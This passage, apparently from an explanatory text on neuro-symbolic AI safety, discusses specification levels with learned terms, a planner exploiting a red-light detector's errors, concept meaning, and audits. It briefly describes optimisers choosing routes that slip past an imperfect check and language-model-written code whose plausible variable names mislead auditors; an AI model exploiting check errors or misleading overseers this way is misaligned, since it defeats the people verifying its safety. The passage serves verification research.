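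The average must account for how the concepts depend on one another. For an image with only a red light, an ideal answer gives probability one half to "red light only" and one half to "car only". If a program treats the two concepts as independent, each with probability one half, it gives probability one quarter to "neither", and the probability of braking falls from 100% to 75%. Many neuro-symbolic programs assume this independence because it makes inference faster.

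### Specifications with neural parts

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7, which would encode everything humans might want. Level 3 is a hand-written specification of a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise. At Level 4, people write the specification in logic but use networks for some of its terms, without interpreting what is inside them. For example, "the car never enters a junction while *R* is true" is a Level 4 specification if *R* is a network that detects red lights. Level 5 requires humans to audit every part.

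The case for Level 4 is that nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a red light, so a rule about red lights in camera images needs a learned term. The rest of the rule is still readable, so an auditor can find the one learned term and concentrate on testing it, which is much less work than auditing a network that drives the car directly.

The case against relying on learned variables follows from problems that Dalrymple and colleagues describe for learned specifications in general. Even unlimited data often can't determine what people want, and the learned result is usually not interpretable. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises it. Suppose a planner considers 300 routes that all pass a red light, and the detector misses each violation independently with probability 1%. The chance that at least one route passes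 the check is 95%, and the planner will choose that route if it is the fastest. A detector that is 99% accurate on ordinary images can therefore be almost useless as a constraint on a planner that searches widely.

Level 4 seems defensible where people have tested the learned terms against labels and the system has few ways to search for their errors. Avoiding the learned term is better where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can sometimes formalise the safety of a whole vehicle even if they can't formalise what its object detector should do. For example, a specification could limit the distance to any obstacle without classifying the obstacle. If traffic lights broadcast their state by radio, the rule about red lights could use the broadcast.

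### Which variables keep their meaning

Hybrid programs are supposed to be interpretable because people write their structure by hand. Users can trace a decision back to the concepts behind it. Marconato and colleagues count this as a main benefit of neuro-symbolic systems, but point out that it depends on the concepts being right. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian may give the clear but false explanation that it stopped for a red light.

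The structure fixes the meaning of some variables but not others:

| Variable | What fixes its meaning |
|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | The sensor that measures it |
| The coin's bias | The hand-written likelihood, which uses it as the chance of heads |
| The number of visitors to the theme park | The park's records, although a network computes its distribution |
| The friction coefficient in a stopping-distance formula | The formula, if the data include speeds and distances |
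| The two modes of the machine with warning lights | The pattern of lights in each mode, but not which mode comes first |
| An output named "red light", trained on braking decisions | The braking rule, but only in part |
| The autoencoder's latent numbers | Nothing, apart from their joint distribution |

A network elsewhere in the program can loosen a meaning that a formula would otherwise fix. In the stopping-distance example, suppose a network can correct the formula by up to 5 metres either way. Any friction coefficient from about 0.60 to 0.84 then fits a stop of 29 metres from 20 metres per second equally well. With an unlimited correction, any coefficient would fit, and the variable would no longer represent friction. The limit that makes the correction easy to verify therefore also protects the variable's meaning.

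Interpretability methods can test some networks that have no explicit concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues use one called TCAV, which compares a network's internal activity on images with and without a concept, such as a red light, and looks for a direction that separates them. Finding one shows that the network's activity contains information about red lights, but not that its decisions depend on that information.

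A labelled audit is more direct. If the red-light variable is right on all 299 randomly chosen frames that show a red light and no car, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such frames. The frames have to show one concept without the other, because frames that show both can't reveal whether the two variables have been swapped. Testing 20 concepts this way takes about 6,000 frames, and testing for false alarms takes about 6,000 more. The result holds only for conditions like those in the sample, and it doesn't protect against a planner that searches for the remaining errors.

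Auditing the variables isn't enough if the rules are learned too. Marconato and colleagues report that systems that learn both can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still give the right answers in training, and that labelling the concepts doesn't always lead to the correct rules. They also cite work from 2025 in which language models wrote both the concepts and the program for a task and reached high accuracy with concepts that didn't match their names. This is a particular problem for world models that language models write, because a plausible variable name may be the main reason a reader trusts the code.
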